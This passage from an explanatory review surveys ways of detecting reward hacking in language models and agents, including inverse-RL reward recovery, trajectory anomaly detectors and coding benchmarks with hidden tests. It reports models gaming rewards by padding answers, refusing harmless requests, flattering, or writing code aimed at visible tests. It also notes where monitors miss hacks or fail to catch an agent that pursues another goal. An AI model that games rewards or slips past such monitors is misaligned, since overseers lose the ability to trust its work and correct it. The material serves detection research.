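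The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and compared each with the recovered version. The two agreed on which of two responses was better in 84% to 88% of cases. Their rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89 in every case.

By this definition, the recovered reward reflects everything that training changed, good or bad. The distance from a trusted policy had the same limitation in Pan and colleagues' tests, so Beigi and colleagues add examples of known hacks. They split the recovered reward into thousands of small features and look for those that contribute unusually much to the hacked responses. For a model that had learned to pad its answers, they found 22 such features, including repetition and unnecessary caveats. A new response's anomaly score is how much such features contribute to it.

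| Kind of hacking | AUROC of IR³ | AUROC of the faulty reward | AUROC of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially faulty reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The method beats the simple rules by a wide margin except on padding, where the length of an answer already reveals much of the padding. But it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against kinds nobody has anticipated. The method also works only after training has finished.

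A simpler check would measure how much the trained model's output differs overall from the original's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that this is insufficient, because a model can adopt a flattering tone, for example, with little effect on the overall difference. The survey describes a shift towards methods that examine a model's internal states instead.

### From text to action

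All of these IRL studies score text. Bou and colleagues treat each response as a single action, and their responses were only about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. This avoids potential shaping, since there is no later state whose value could shift the reward. But a language-model agent carries out a task over many steps, such as searching files, running a program, reading the error message and trying something else. A reward that identifies rude sentences does not show whether the agent ran the program to complete the task or to get around it.

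Several detectors examine agents' actions, though none of those below infers a reward. *TraceAegis* (2025) classifies an agent's run as normal or abnormal using a record of its tool calls, including their order, inputs and outputs. An operator can collect this record at the network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a small recurrent network and reports an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks, at 32 milliseconds per check. A language-model judge reaches an F1 of up to 0.95 but takes 556 to 734 milliseconds, which is too slow for real-time use according to the paper. The F1 may be lower when anomalies are rare. Suppose precision and recall were both 94% in a test where half the runs were anomalous. The false-positive rate would then be 6%, and if one run in a hundred were anomalous, only about 14% of alarms would be correct.

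*TrajAD* (2026) checks each step as the agent takes it, so that the operator can stop a run before the next step. The researchers created anomalies by altering a step in correct runs and continuing the runs from there. General-purpose language models struggled to tell these altered runs from normal ones, but a detector trained for the task did better. This approach suits detecting mistakes, but an agent that skilfully pursues another goal may not take a wrong step of this kind, just as the lander that saved fuel flew without errors.

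The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates studies that look for failures in execution from those that look for safety risks, though some cover both. It also notes that some detectors assess a whole run, while others locate the suspicious part. Locating it helps an operator, who may otherwise have to read hundreds of steps to find what triggered an alarm.

Among the wrong goals a language-model agent might pursue, reward hacking has the clearest tests. In *EvilGenie* (2025), agents write programs that have to pass a set of tests they can see. A second, hidden set helps detect hacking, because an honest solution should pass it and a hack written for the visible tests should fail. *EvilGenie* also uses language-model judges and other automated checks to detect hacking. The researchers reviewed every flagged case by hand to get a verified false-positive rate for each method.

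The researchers assumed the unflagged cases were honest without reviewing them. The number of hacks they found is therefore a minimum, and recall is uncertain. For example, if the checks found 30 hacks and missed 10, they would appear to have caught everything, but their true recall would be 75%. The researchers also found that an agent can hack and still fail the *visible* tests, so a study that examines only successful programs will miss some hacks.

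*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) deals with this by building opportunities to cheat into the environment. The designers know what the shortcuts are, so the software can record with certainty whether an agent took one. Researchers could use these runs to measure a detector's true recall as well as its false-positive rate, though only for the planted shortcuts.

These are benchmark results, and none gives a detection rate for developers' monitoring of their own deployed agents. A search of research preprints in October 2026 found no IRL detector tested on deployed agents.
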